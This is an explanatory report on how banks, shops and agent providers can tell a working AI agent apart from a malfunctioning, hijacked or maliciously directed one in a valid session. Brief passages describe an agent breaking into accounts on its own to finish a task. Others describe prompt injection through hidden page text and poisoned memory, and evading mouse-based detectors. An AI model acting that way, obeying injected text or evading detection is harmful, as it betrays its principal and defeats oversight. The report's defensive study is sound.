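# Telling apart helpful, malfunctioning and malicious AI agents within one authorised session

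## What an approved session proves, and three conditions it cannot tell apart

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a web page, filling in a form or sending a payment, and other software carries them out. People and firms use agents to shop, pay bills and administer computer systems. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent needs access to the principal's accounts, and it usually gets this through a session. A session begins with one successful login or grant of permission, and while it lasts, the website or bank accepts further requests without requiring another.

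An approved session shows that somebody opened it properly. Inside it, an agent may do its job, make a harmful mistake or carry out an attacker's aim, and its requests can carry the same valid credentials in every case. The observer, meaning whoever must judge the agent (a website, a bank, a payment network, the agent's provider or the principal), has to work out which is happening from partial data. A bank can accept every action in a session because the session began properly (session-level trust), or it can ask for proof of consent tied to one action and its details, such as payee and amount (transaction-level approval).

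### How a session opens, and how an agent comes to act in it

When a customer logs in to her bank's website, she proves who she is with a password, a passkey or a code. The bank's server then sends her browser a random secret, and the browser returns it with every later request, usually in a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores for the site. *Session Management*, a chapter of the identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires the secret to be at least 64 bits long and generated in direct response to the login. Under the same rules, possession of the secret keeps the session going, and the bank does not check again who is typing.

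An approved session has two time limits. One ends the session after a fixed period and the other after a period of inactivity, and logging in again resets both. NIST says the purpose of logging in again is to confirm that the customer is still there. But any activity resets the inactivity limit, including an agent's clicks, so an agent can keep the session open while the customer is asleep, until the fixed limit is reached.

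The other common way to get access is OAuth, a standard that lets one application use an account at another without learning the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles: the resource owner (the user), the client (the application that wants access), the authorization server (which obtains the user's approval and issues credentials) and the resource server (which holds the data or performs the service). The client asks the user for permission and receives a grant. It exchanges the grant for an access token, a string that represents a particular scope and lifetime of access, and presents the token with each request. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens of equal or narrower scope without asking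 the user again.

An agent's scope might be "read the calendar" or "place orders". Such a scope names a class of actions but not the details, such as the shop, item or price of an order. The token also does not show that anyone is watching. NIST forbids services to treat an access token on its own as a sign that the user is present, since the token may stay valid long after she has left. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorised them, and asks organisations to decide whether the agents' credentials then expire, transfer or need renewed authorisation.

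Some agents skip OAuth and operate a browser in which the principal has already logged in, so their requests carry her cookie. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that such agents bypass the controls that services have built into their APIs. Even when an agent uses an API, South notes, the service often logs its call in the same way as an action by the user. A better token would name both the user who delegated and the agent that acted, and the standards already have a field for this. But in an industry survey cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% used shared keys for them.

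### Identity, permission and intent

Suppose a principal tells her agent to reorder printer ink for no more than 40 dollars. She wants one box of ink for her printer, delivered to her address. The shop uses authentication to establish whose account the agent is using, and authorisation to establish what the account and token permit, which here includes placing orders. Both checks still succeed if the agent orders ten boxes or sends gift cards to a stranger.

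With older software, permission closely matched intent because the user pressed the button herself. South describes a click or a submitted form as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent instead interprets a sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, and acts on its interpretation. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that authentication establishes who is connected but gives the receiving service no way to decide whether the next action is within the agent's task.

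In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the payment-dispute firm Chargebacks911, says the most neglected assumption is that a technically authorised transaction will always reflect what the user wanted. He also describes "intent drift", in which a standing permission stays valid after the user's wishes have changed. Kossmann's firm has a commercial interest in disputed purchases, and he gives no figures on how often authorised purchases differ from what users want. However often this happens, there is a logical gap between authorisation and intent, which payment mandates (signed records of what a principal authorised an agent to buy or pay) are meant to fill.

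### Working, malfunctioning and malicious

An agent is working as intended when it pursues what its principal asked for, by means the principal would accept. An agent that gets the ink at a discount by guessing the password to someone else's trade account has fulfilled the request, but by means its principal would reject.

That case is a malfunction, which covers any harmful or unwanted action by an agent that no attacker is steering. The usual causes are a misread request, an invented tool call, a loop that repeats an order, or a new model version that behaves differently from the last. An agent that breaks into a system of its own accord to finish a task is also malfunctioning under this definition, however methodical or malicious its steps look, because no attacker is steering it.

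In the malicious condition, someone wants the harm and can cause it in several ways. The one specific to agents is hijacking, in which an honest principal's agent carries out an attacker's aim. The usual technique is prompt injection, where the attacker changes what the agent does by placing text in content it will read. A product page might contain a line, invisible to human shoppers, that instructs any agent to change the delivery address. This works because a language model receives both its principal's request and the page's contents as text, and nothing in its design reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the page as an order. Otsuka and colleagues call the result puppeteering. The token is correctly signed, the model is the registered one and every cryptographic check succeeds, but the agent is following the attacker's instructions.

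The injection can occur in an earlier session than the harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that an agent retrieves during a routine search and that corrupts its long-term memory, affecting an unrelated session weeks later. Chu also observes that a combination of individually authorised actions can cause harm. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and send email, but cause harm by doing one after the other.

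In a stolen session, the attacker obtains the cookie or token and sends his own requests with it, without needing to influence the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for binding agents' credentials to hardware, distinguishes an attacker who controls the text an agent reads from malicious code on the agent's machine and from a hostile server that can observe and replay the traffic it receives. It notes that OAuth 2.1 and the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, currently issue bearer tokens by default, which work for any program that holds them. A known remedy is to make the client sign each request with a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. This does not stop prompt injection, because the hijacked agent holds the key and signs the malicious requests itself.

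The last case is the malicious operator, a person who directs an agent to do harm through an account that passed the checks. The agent may follow its principal's instructions faithfully, in which case comparing them with its actions will reveal no discrepancy. It counts as malicious because of the principal's intent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents that work across organisations, makes roughly the same division by listing compromised agents, stolen certificates and malicious insiders as separate threats.

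Security researchers understood this sort of hijacking long before language models. Its name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also specify a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user specified the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

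Nobody had stolen a password, and the code that wrote the output was correct. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. He preferred to solve this with a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. To send output to the billing file, the user would then have to supply a capability for that file, and the user did not have one.

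An agent with a shopping token is in a similar position, because its authority comes from the principal but the choice of target may come from a web page. OAuth does not prevent this, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, since it confirms only that the token is valid and has the right scopes. Hardy's compiler received the file name through a separate, labelled input, but an agent's model has to infer from running text which words are instructions, so a designer cannot apply Hardy's cure simply by labelling the inputs. The idea of tying permission to one target still applies to agents, and an approval that names a payee and an amount comes close to it.

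Companies face a similar problem with their own staff. Insider-threat teams commonly distinguish the negligent insider, who causes harm through carelessness, from the compromised insider, whose account or actions an outsider controls, and from the malicious insider, who intends harm. A malfunctioning agent corresponds to the negligent insider, a hijacked agent or stolen session to the compromised one, and a malicious operator to the malicious one. The comparison is useful mainly because those teams learned that a valid badge or password does not show which kind of insider they have. It is weaker on motive, because an investigator can interview an employee and look at her debts or grievances, whereas any motive behind an agent's actions belongs to a person elsewhere, possibly one with no connection to the account.

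### What each observer can see

The evidence that would separate these conditions is split between different parties. The table shows what each party usually has, though a particular contract or product may give an observer more.

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Website or bank | Login, session secret or token, requests, timing, device and network data, account history, payee and amount | The principal's instruction; other pages the agent read; the model's reasoning |
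| Payment network | Card or account reference, merchant, amount, time, patterns across many merchants and banks | Activity on the site before payment; the basket in detail; the instruction |
| Agent provider | The instruction, content the agent read, tool calls, results and any written reasoning that it keeps | The bank's history of the payee; what happens after delivery; the operator's real purpose |
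| Principal | What she wanted, the final result, statements and receipts | Text hidden in pages; most intermediate steps; the same attack on other people |

The provider is best placed to detect prompt injection, because its execution log (the record of an agent's inputs, tool calls and results) may contain the injected text. A bank or payment network is best placed to notice that a payee has received money from forty defrauded customers. Only the principal knows what she wanted, so her account usually exposes a malfunction. If she is the malicious operator, however, she still knows the intent best but has a reason to lie about it.

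Whether a company can detect an agent at all can depend on where it monitors activity. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how companies might find agents that employees run without approval. They note that an unapproved script and an approved application look alike from the network if they call the same model provider, because network monitoring shows the connection but not the process behind it. Software on the employee's computer can identify the process, but it cannot inspect an agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud.

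### When the data can separate the conditions

There is a simple mathematical limit on any detector. Let x stand for everything an observer records about a session, and let a test be any rule that raises an alarm when x falls in some set A. If hijacked agents and honest agents produce records with the same probability distribution, then

P(x in A | hijacked) = P(x in A | working as intended)

for every possible A. A rule that catches 30% of the hijacked agents also accuses 30% of the honest ones, and the observer could do as well by drawing lots. A cleverer algorithm does not help, and neither does more data of the same kind.

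If the distributions differ, the size of the difference limits how accurately any test can tell the two conditions apart. Statisticians measure this difference by the total variation distance D, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of records. When the two conditions are equally common, the best test is right with probability 1/2 + D/2, which is 50% when D is 0, 60% when D is 0.2, and 100% when D is 1.

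This limit applies to a specific pair of conditions and one observer's data. An ink order from a hijacked agent may look ordinary to the shop but stand out to the provider, whose data x includes the web page with the injected sentence.

Canale and Soulis use the same reasoning in their search for unapproved agents. They define an agent's "behavioural twin" as the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI, with an identical pattern of processes and connections. A detector that considers only behaviour must classify both the same way. They tested this on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, among other programs. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin, while their own detector, which also looked up the identity of the remote service, flagged none. They acknowledge that the test was too small to rank detectors, and that real agents and real automation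 differ in ways their rules ignored, such as the timing of a model's output. Such differences may well show that a visitor is an agent.

They do not obviously show whose aim the agent is serving. Canale and Soulis separated the twins by adding identity, but that does not work here because a hijacked agent and an honest one have the same identity, model and session. The two differ in the text they have read and in how well their actions fit the principal's request, and a shop normally can't see either. It must rely on traces the attack leaves in the actions themselves, such as an unfamiliar delivery address. The two distributions are probably rarely identical, since an attacker usually wants the money or the goods to go somewhere new, but an attacker who knows the detector can still keep the difference small.

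Small differences add up over many observations. Suppose some sign appears in 60% of a hijacked agent's actions and 50% of an honest agent's. If the actions are independent, an observer needs about 150 of them, on average, to shift the odds by a factor of 20. That may be feasible for an agent that administers servers all day, but a fraudulent transfer takes only one action.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability under one condition divided by its probability under the other. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A detector with a high ratio can therefore still give poor results when the condition it looks for is rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued on these grounds that the false-alarm rate, rather than the share of attacks caught, limits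 systems that detect intruders in computer networks.

Suppose that out of 100,000 agent sessions, 100 are malicious, 1,000 are malfunctioning and the rest are helpful. A detector flags 95% of the malicious sessions, 95% of the malfunctioning ones and 1% of the helpful ones.

| Condition | Sessions | Share flagged | Alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95% | 95 | 4.7% |
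| Malfunctioning | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 46.7% |
| Working as intended | 98,900 | 1% | 989 | 48.6% |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,034 | 100% |

Fewer than one alarm in twenty comes from an attack. An alarm is 95 times as likely in a malicious session as in a working one (a likelihood ratio of 95), so it raises the odds of malicious to working from 1:989 to about 1:10. But an alarm is equally likely in malicious and malfunctioning sessions, so the odds between those two stay at 1:10. The alarm is therefore evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't help distinguish an attack from a malfunction.

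Reducing false alarms, the improvement that follows from Axelsson's argument, has a limited effect here. If the detector never flagged a working session, 1,045 alarms would remain, and 95 of them, or 9.1%, would be malicious. Raising that share further requires a different signal, one whose likelihood ratio between malice and malfunction is well above 1. Suppose a second check, perhaps a search for injected text in the pages the agent read, flags 80% of the malicious sessions that the detector flagged and 4% of all other sessions it flagged. About 154 cases would remain, of which 76 would be malicious. A human investigator could work with a rate of roughly half, but one check or the other would miss 24 attacks.

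All these numbers depend on the assumed base rates, so they are not estimates. If malfunctions were a hundred times as common as attacks instead of ten times, the 9.1% ceiling would fall to about 1%.

### Why the cause matters

The observer can block a harmful transaction without knowing which condition caused it, and this is often right. Choosing the next step is harder, because a measure that ends one condition can leave another unchanged.

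NIST's guidance for suspected fraud during a session is to make the user log in again, end the session or notify support staff. A fresh login works well against a stolen session, because the thief has the cookie but not the passkey, and the bank can revoke the old tokens. If an agent has been hijacked, the honest principal passes the login and the agent resumes work with the attacker's text still in its context or memory. Someone has to clear that text, find the page it came from and warn others whose agents may read it. A malfunctioning agent will also be unchanged after a login. Its principal needs the order reversed and the permission narrowed, and its provider needs to find the fault.

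Asking the principal to confirm the particular payment depends on her seeing the true payee and amount and reading them. If she does, it catches the mistaken order and the hijacked one, and also the thief's order if the question reaches her on a device he does not control. A malicious operator will confirm the payment, so in that case the observer needs evidence about the person and the harm. The remedy is then to close the account, preserve the records and perhaps involve the police.

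In the invented figures, a bank that guessed all 2,034 alarms were crimes would freeze the accounts of 1,939 customers whose agents had made a mistake or done nothing wrong. If it guessed they were all mistakes, it would reverse the payments, restore access and give 95 attackers another attempt.

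## Online banking malware and the move to approving each payment

Banks faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed. From the mid-2000s, criminals infected customers' computers with malware that changed payments inside sessions the customers had opened themselves. Augusto Paes de Barros presented the technique in a 2005 talk, and Philipp Gühring later named it the man-in-the-browser attack. By 2010 criminals were using it to get past banks' authentication, according to a researcher at the security firm SecureWorks cited in Prince's *Understanding Man-in-the-Browser Attacks Targeting Online Banks* (2010). *Protecting financial institutions from man-in-the-browser attacks* (2014) reports that attackers had targeted over 1,400 financial institutions with banking malware.

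### How Zeus altered a payment

Zeus was one of the best-known of these programs. Once on a customer's computer, it attached itself to the browser and waited for the customer to visit a bank's website. It carried a list of banks with instructions for modifying each one's pages, and according to Dell SecureWorks, it could add to or change a page before the browser displayed it. Encryption didn't prevent this, because it protects data travelling between the browser and the bank, and Zeus worked inside the browser, where the data is readable.

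Suppose the customer logs in and enters a transfer of €480 to a roofer. When she submits it, the malware replaces the roofer's account number with a thief's and perhaps raises the amount. The browser encrypts the altered request and sends it with her genuine session cookie. The bank replies with a page that confirms a payment to the thief, but the malware puts the roofer's details back before she sees it. Mushaq explains in *Man in the Browser* that the bank receives an instruction the customer didn't intend, and that she may be looking at a page the bank never sent.

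The malware could steal money even when the customer made no payment. IBM describes variants that waited for the customer to log in, then added a new payee and transferred money in the background. They did this by inserting a script that imitated a real user's actions. SecurityWeek says Zeus and similar programs generated fraudulent transactions the same way.

The login, device and internet address all looked right to the bank because the customer had logged in herself and the request came from her laptop at her home. These signs are equally probable whether or not malware has changed the payment (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the bank can't use them to detect a change. Only the payment itself, such as a new payee or an odd amount, and any traces the malware left in the session could help.

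### Layered controls and codes for one payment

US banks had already strengthened their logins after the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US bank supervisors, issued guidance on online authentication in 2005. According to SecureIDNews' *FFIEC releases banking authentication guidance*, banks began showing customers a familiar picture to prove the site was genuine, or requiring a particular cookie on the computer before allowing a login. The cookie requirement hinders a thief who logs in from his own computer, but not malware on the customer's computer, where the cookie is already stored.

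In June 2011 the FFIEC (2011) issued a supplement that raised its expectations of banks, because supervisors thought the earlier controls had become less effective. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FFIEC Releases New Authentication Guidance for Online Banking* (2011) gives their main example as "corporate account takeover", in which criminals gain control of a business's online banking. Bloomstine's *Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2011) summarises the supplement as telling banks to layer several controls for high-risk transactions rather than rely on only one or two. A bank might combine a transfer limit with a phone call to the customer and a check for unusual payments, so that a thief who defeats one still faces the others. FDIC's *FFIEC Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2011) gave banks until 1 January 2012 to comply.

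One layer of defence was to watch the session for signs of malware. IBM, which sold such protection, reported that banks using it could detect and block several man-in-the-browser families. *Protecting financial institutions from man-in-the-browser attacks* proposes placing an invisible decoy in the page and raising an alert when malware injects its script into the decoy. Some banks looked for form fields they had not asked for, a sign that malware had added questions to the page. Maor (2013) describes malware that evaded this check by showing the victim an entire page of its own and passing on to the bank only the fields the bank expected.

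The other approach tied the customer's approval to a specific payment. An ordinary one-time code shows only that someone has the customer's phone or code generator at that moment. If the customer types the code into an infected browser, the malware can use it to approve a different transfer. A code computed from the payee and amount won't work for any other transfer, provided the malware cannot reach the key that produces it.

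European law adopted this idea as "dynamic linking". It is part of strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of different kinds, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. The detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The code the provider accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the integrity of the details it displays. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, but its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities.

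### One payment through dynamic linking

Take the €480 payment again, and let the roofer's account end in 7712 and the thief's in 3301. The bank and an app on the customer's phone share a secret key K. The browser on her laptop, where the malware is, does not have it. When the bank receives the payment, it sends the details to the phone, which displays "€480 to 7712". She approves with her fingerprint, and the app computes

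C = f(K, 480, 7712, n)

where n is a number used only once and f is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any input changes. (A real system would use more of the account number.) Before paying, the bank computes the code again from the payment it is about to execute and compares the two.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| After approval, the payee becomes 3301 | The codes differ and the bank refuses |
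| After approval, the amount becomes €4,800 | The codes differ and the bank refuses |
| The malware submits C again for a second payment | The bank has already used n and refuses |
| After approval, the payment reference changes from "roof" to "deposit" | The code remains valid, since it covers only payee and amount |
| Before approval, the request becomes €4,800 to 3301 | The phone shows the thief's details, and the code is valid if she approves |

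If the code has six digits, a payment altered after approval would match it by chance about once in a million attempts, so the cryptography protects well against such changes. But malware can just as easily alter the payment before approval, and then the only safeguard is the customer checking the payment details on her phone.

The protection the code gives also depends on what counts as the payee. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a query to the European Banking Authority, concerns whether the code may cover only part of the payee's identifier. If it covered only the last four digits, a thief whose account number also ended in 7712 could receive the roofer's money with a valid code.

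When a company approves a batch of payments at once, the regulation requires a code specific to the total and the specified payees. Another query to the EBA concerned the size of these batches, since one file might contain thousands of account numbers, too many for anyone to check on a phone. The wording also leaves a gap, because moving €1,000 from one listed supplier to another would change neither the total nor the list of payees.

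### A valid code for the wrong payment

Criminals soon found that they could ask the customer for the code. Schneier (2012), in *Man-in-the-Middle Bank Fraud Attack*, reproduced an account of Tatanga, a banking trojan that attacked customers who used chipTAN, a system in which a handheld reader generates a code for each transfer. Tatanga examined the customer's accounts, chose the one it could steal the most from and started a transfer. It then showed her a message, apparently from the bank, asking her to generate a code as part of a "test". The code she generated and typed in was for the thief's transfer, so she unknowingly approved it.

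Criminals now often persuade the customer to make the payment herself instead of using malware. UK banks call this authorised push payment fraud. It cost £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% from 2024, across 248,070 cases, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking trade body. Fraud in which a criminal gets into someone's internet banking and sends money out cost £52.6 million, about a third of its 2020 level. Security probably accounts for part of that fall, but UK Finance notes that people also use internet banking less as they move to mobile apps.

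Authorised fraud continued to rise in the first half of 2026. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports losses of £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, and 138,345 cases, up 25%. Losses from the older type, unauthorised internet, telephone and mobile banking fraud, rose 15% to £56.2 million in the same six months, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*.

In about a quarter of the authorised losses in 2025, the customer meant to pay someone legitimate and a criminal redirected the money, for example with a false invoice. Checking the payee's name can catch some of these cases. In the other three quarters, the customer paid the person she intended to pay, such as a seller with no goods or a promoter of a fictitious investment. Dynamic linking can't detect this kind of fraud, because the payee and amount are the ones she intended and her mistake is about what she will get for the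 money.

The European figures are similar. Fraud losses on credit transfers in the European Economic Area rose 16% to €2.2 billion in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of them (ECB, 2025). Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of fraudulent transfers by value (Payment Expert, 2025). More recent data cover only the euro area. Payment fraud of all kinds there came to €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, up 8% from a year earlier (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

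The ECB and EBA found lower fraud rates on payments with strong authentication, especially by card, but the effect on credit transfers was "less clear". According to one set of statistics for 2025, republished by RegAlert, 94% of fraudulent electronic transfers had passed secure authentication. This does not show that authentication is useless, because the figure leaves out attempts that authentication stopped. If 94% of honest transfers also passed, a successful check would be no evidence for or against fraud among completed transfers.

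Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud* calls the check highly effective against honest mistakes but more limited against sophisticated fraud, because criminals use accounts with matching names or borrow legitimate accounts.

### Which assumptions fail when an agent pays

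Man-in-the-browser malware is a close precedent for the bank's side of the problem. A hijacked agent, like an infected browser, sends requests from the right device in a session the customer opened properly. Zeus altered the customer's payment on its way to the bank, and dynamic linking protects against such changes. Prompt injection acts earlier, corrupting the choice of payee, because the agent reads the attacker's text before choosing.

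Dynamic linking assumes that a person is there to approve each payment. If the agent holds the key K and approves payments by itself, it will compute a valid code for a payment to the thief's account. A malfunctioning agent will do the same for an order nobody wanted. The bank then knows only that the payment details didn't change after the agent approved them, whereas an attentive customer's approval is also evidence that the customer wanted the payment.

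Sending each payment to the principal's phone for approval means a person checks it again, but she may know less about the payment than someone who entered it personally. The customer who paid the roofer had just typed the roofer's account number and could recognise a different one. A principal who asked for printer ink may have left the choice of shop to the agent. If her phone shows an unfamiliar company name, she can't easily tell whether it belongs to the shop, the shop's payment processor or a thief. She would need to see the agent's reasons for choosing that payee, but a hijacked agent could give false ones.

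The approval must also reach her through a channel the agent does not control. In the roofer example, the phone was safe because the malware was on the laptop. But some banks send codes by email or text, and many people would like an agent to read those messages. Tatanga had to trick the customer into handing over a code, whereas an agent with access to her messages can read it. This problem is avoidable if the agent runs on a provider's servers and the key stays in an app on her phone that the agent cannot operate. That separation may be better than when she banks and approves on the same phone.

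Even a careful principal who checks payments on a separate phone may miss a fraudulent purchase, because the payee and amount don't show what is being bought or who will receive it. Suppose she expects to pay her usual shop 40 dollars for ink, but a hijacked agent orders a 40-dollar gift card from that shop for a stranger. The phone shows the payee and amount she expects, and the approval code is valid. A bank transfer to a roofer is less vulnerable, because what matters most is where the money goes. Signed mandates for agents are meant to cover the missing details, such as the item.

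An agent may also make too many payments for anyone to read. The principal could then approve a daily total, as companies do with batches, but a batch lists its payees in advance, and an agent may not yet have found them. A closer model is the variable recurring payment in UK open banking, where a customer consents once to a series of payments within set limits. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) finds less fraud on these than on single immediate payments. This is weak evidence for giving agents a similar permission, because variable recurring payments began as a way to move money between a customer's own accounts, where a thief has little to gain, and a program that reads strangers' web pages could never choose the payee. A spending limit would cap what a hijacked agent could take, but every payment within the limit would go through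 without further approval.

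## Seven browsing agents on a test website, and the detectors banks now use

When an agent can approve its own payments, the bank needs other evidence about what is happening in the session. It can't read the principal's instruction or the pages the agent has visited, but it can record how the visitor uses the bank's website. People type unevenly and move the mouse in curves, but current agents mostly don't. Several companies now sell banks software that looks for this difference.

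The software uses two kinds of evidence. A browser fingerprint is a set of properties that a browser reveals to any page it loads, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A behavioural fingerprint describes how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In experiments, the two together very reliably detect that an agent is operating the page, and usually identify which agent it is. There is far less evidence that they can show whether the agent is malfunctioning or hijacked.

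### The FP-Agent experiment

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website to compare seven browsing agents with human visitors. Five were commercial products: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran in their providers' clouds, and the rest ran on the researchers' computers.

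The site offered three tasks. The first was to book a flight by filling in a long form with a date picker and drop-down menus. The second was to search a shop for keyboards, limit the results to those under $50 and put the first three in the cart. The third was to read a forum thread and post a summary, which visitors were told to type rather than paste. Each visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced each record and stray crawlers could not contaminate the data. A script in the page recorded the browser's properties and each key press, click, scroll and mouse movement.

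Every agent made 1,000 runs, spread equally over the three tasks, and usually finished a task within three minutes. Another 546 runs came from 56 undergraduates working on their own computers. The researchers calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each run. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the runs to identify which of the seven agents, or a human, had produced each one, and tested it on the other 20%. The classifier used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

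They scored it with F1, which combines precision P (the share of runs assigned to a class that belong there) and recall R (the share of a class's runs that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With humans included, the classifier scored 0.82 on browser features alone, 0.9994 on behaviour alone and 1.0, meaning no errors, on the two combined. The test set had about 1,500 runs, so 0.9994 corresponds to roughly one mistake.

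The perfect score is less conclusive about people than about agents, because only about 109 of the test runs were human. A classifier that wrongly labels a share p of people as agents has a (1 − p)^109 chance of making no such error in 109 independent runs. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 2.7%, so a perfect result is compatible with an error rate of about one person in 37, which would be far too high for a bank with millions of logins. The runs also weren't independent, because each student made several. Some of a student's runs probably ended up in the training data, which would have made that student's other runs easier to recognise.

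### Pasted text, jumping pages and missing mouse paths

Browser features performed worst because several agents can produce the same ones. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had the same browser fingerprint on the researchers' Mac. The classifier assigned that fingerprint to Atlas, which had produced it most often in training, so it misidentified some runs by the other two. The remaining agents had more distinctive properties. ChatGPT Agent's browser reported 13 processor cores and only one font, Calibri. Skyvern reported a New York time zone on a computer where the other agents reported Los Angeles.

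This weakness could be worse for a bank than the score of 0.82 indicates. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students and agents used different computers, and Wang and colleagues warn against assuming no overlap in practice. An agent working in a customer's own browser would probably have much the same fingerprint as the customer.

Behaviour was more revealing, beginning with how the visitors entered text.

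| Visitor | How it entered text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Typing | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Typing, but only the last 20 characters of a long text | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filling the field in one step; typing when told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
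| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasting | – | – |

At these averages, a person takes about 2.3 seconds to type "printer ink" and Browser Use takes about 0.17 seconds. The time between key presses varied much more for people, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed. People also often pressed a key before releasing the previous one.

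Some agents' recorded actions were inconsistent. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern repeatedly typed text into a field, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent, perhaps to try several versions the model had written.

The students scrolled smoothly, whereas the agents moved the page in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often brought an item into view instantly, which suggests they had found its position in the page's code. Others moved down in short bursts, apparently taking a screenshot and examining it before scrolling further. Scrolling alone did not reliably identify an agent, since ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average than the students.

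Mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students more clearly. None of the agents moved the pointer between clicks. For each click, the page recorded a single movement at the target, followed immediately by the press and release of the button. The students moved the pointer along a continuous path, and the researchers could measure its curves and changes of direction.

These habits come largely from the software that connects the model to the browser. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, examined 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool. Playwright doesn't generate some of the low-level events that a physical mouse does. Two features, the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks where the pointer jumped to its target, were enough to catch every agent session. Detection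 still worked when the researchers tried to make the mouse movements look human, because those low-level events were still missing. They conclude that the signal is a by-product of browser automation and not evidence of an agent's reasoning.

The human data in that experiment came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, whereas the Claude data came from filling in forms, reading pages and logging in. Some of the measured difference could therefore come from the different tasks. FP-Agent avoids this problem because its agents and students did the same three tasks.

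### Where agent detection weakens

To test how much the task mattered, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on two tasks and tested it on the third. The score on behaviour alone fell from 0.9994 to 0.80 when the third task was the forum, 0.74 when it was the shop and 0.63 when it was flight booking. The score includes confusion between two agents as well as between an agent and a person, so it doesn't show how many agents would pass as human. Still, a bank's website has many forms and menus that may not have been in a detector's training data.

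With browser features added, the classifier scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that browser features make it more robust, but the laboratory setup may partly explain the scores. The agents used the same computers or cloud systems for all three tasks, so the classifier could identify the machine even when the behaviour was unfamiliar. These machine cues would be less helpful across a million customers' laptops.

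Detection also takes time. Accuracy using behaviour alone stopped improving after roughly three minutes, by which time most agents had finished. Detection using the combined features took about one minute. A bank would often have to decide on a payment sooner than that or delay it.

The researchers list other limits. They tested few computers, and their human participants were all undergraduates. The classifier can't identify any agent other than the seven it was trained on. Agents may also come to type and move more like people, and updates may change their fingerprints even when no one is trying to evade detection. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the study.

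Existing detectors that recognise only humans and conventional bots can also mistake AI agents for humans. Choudhary and colleagues trained several such detectors, and three classified between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. A fourth caught every agent session, but it relied on incidental features such as missing scroll events. When the researchers added a separate category for agents, the detectors stopped misclassifying them.

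FP-Agent also tested the AI-blocking controls in the free version of Cloudflare's bot management, a service that many websites use to filter traffic. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because Manus identifies itself. The controls also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet kept working from the researchers' computers.

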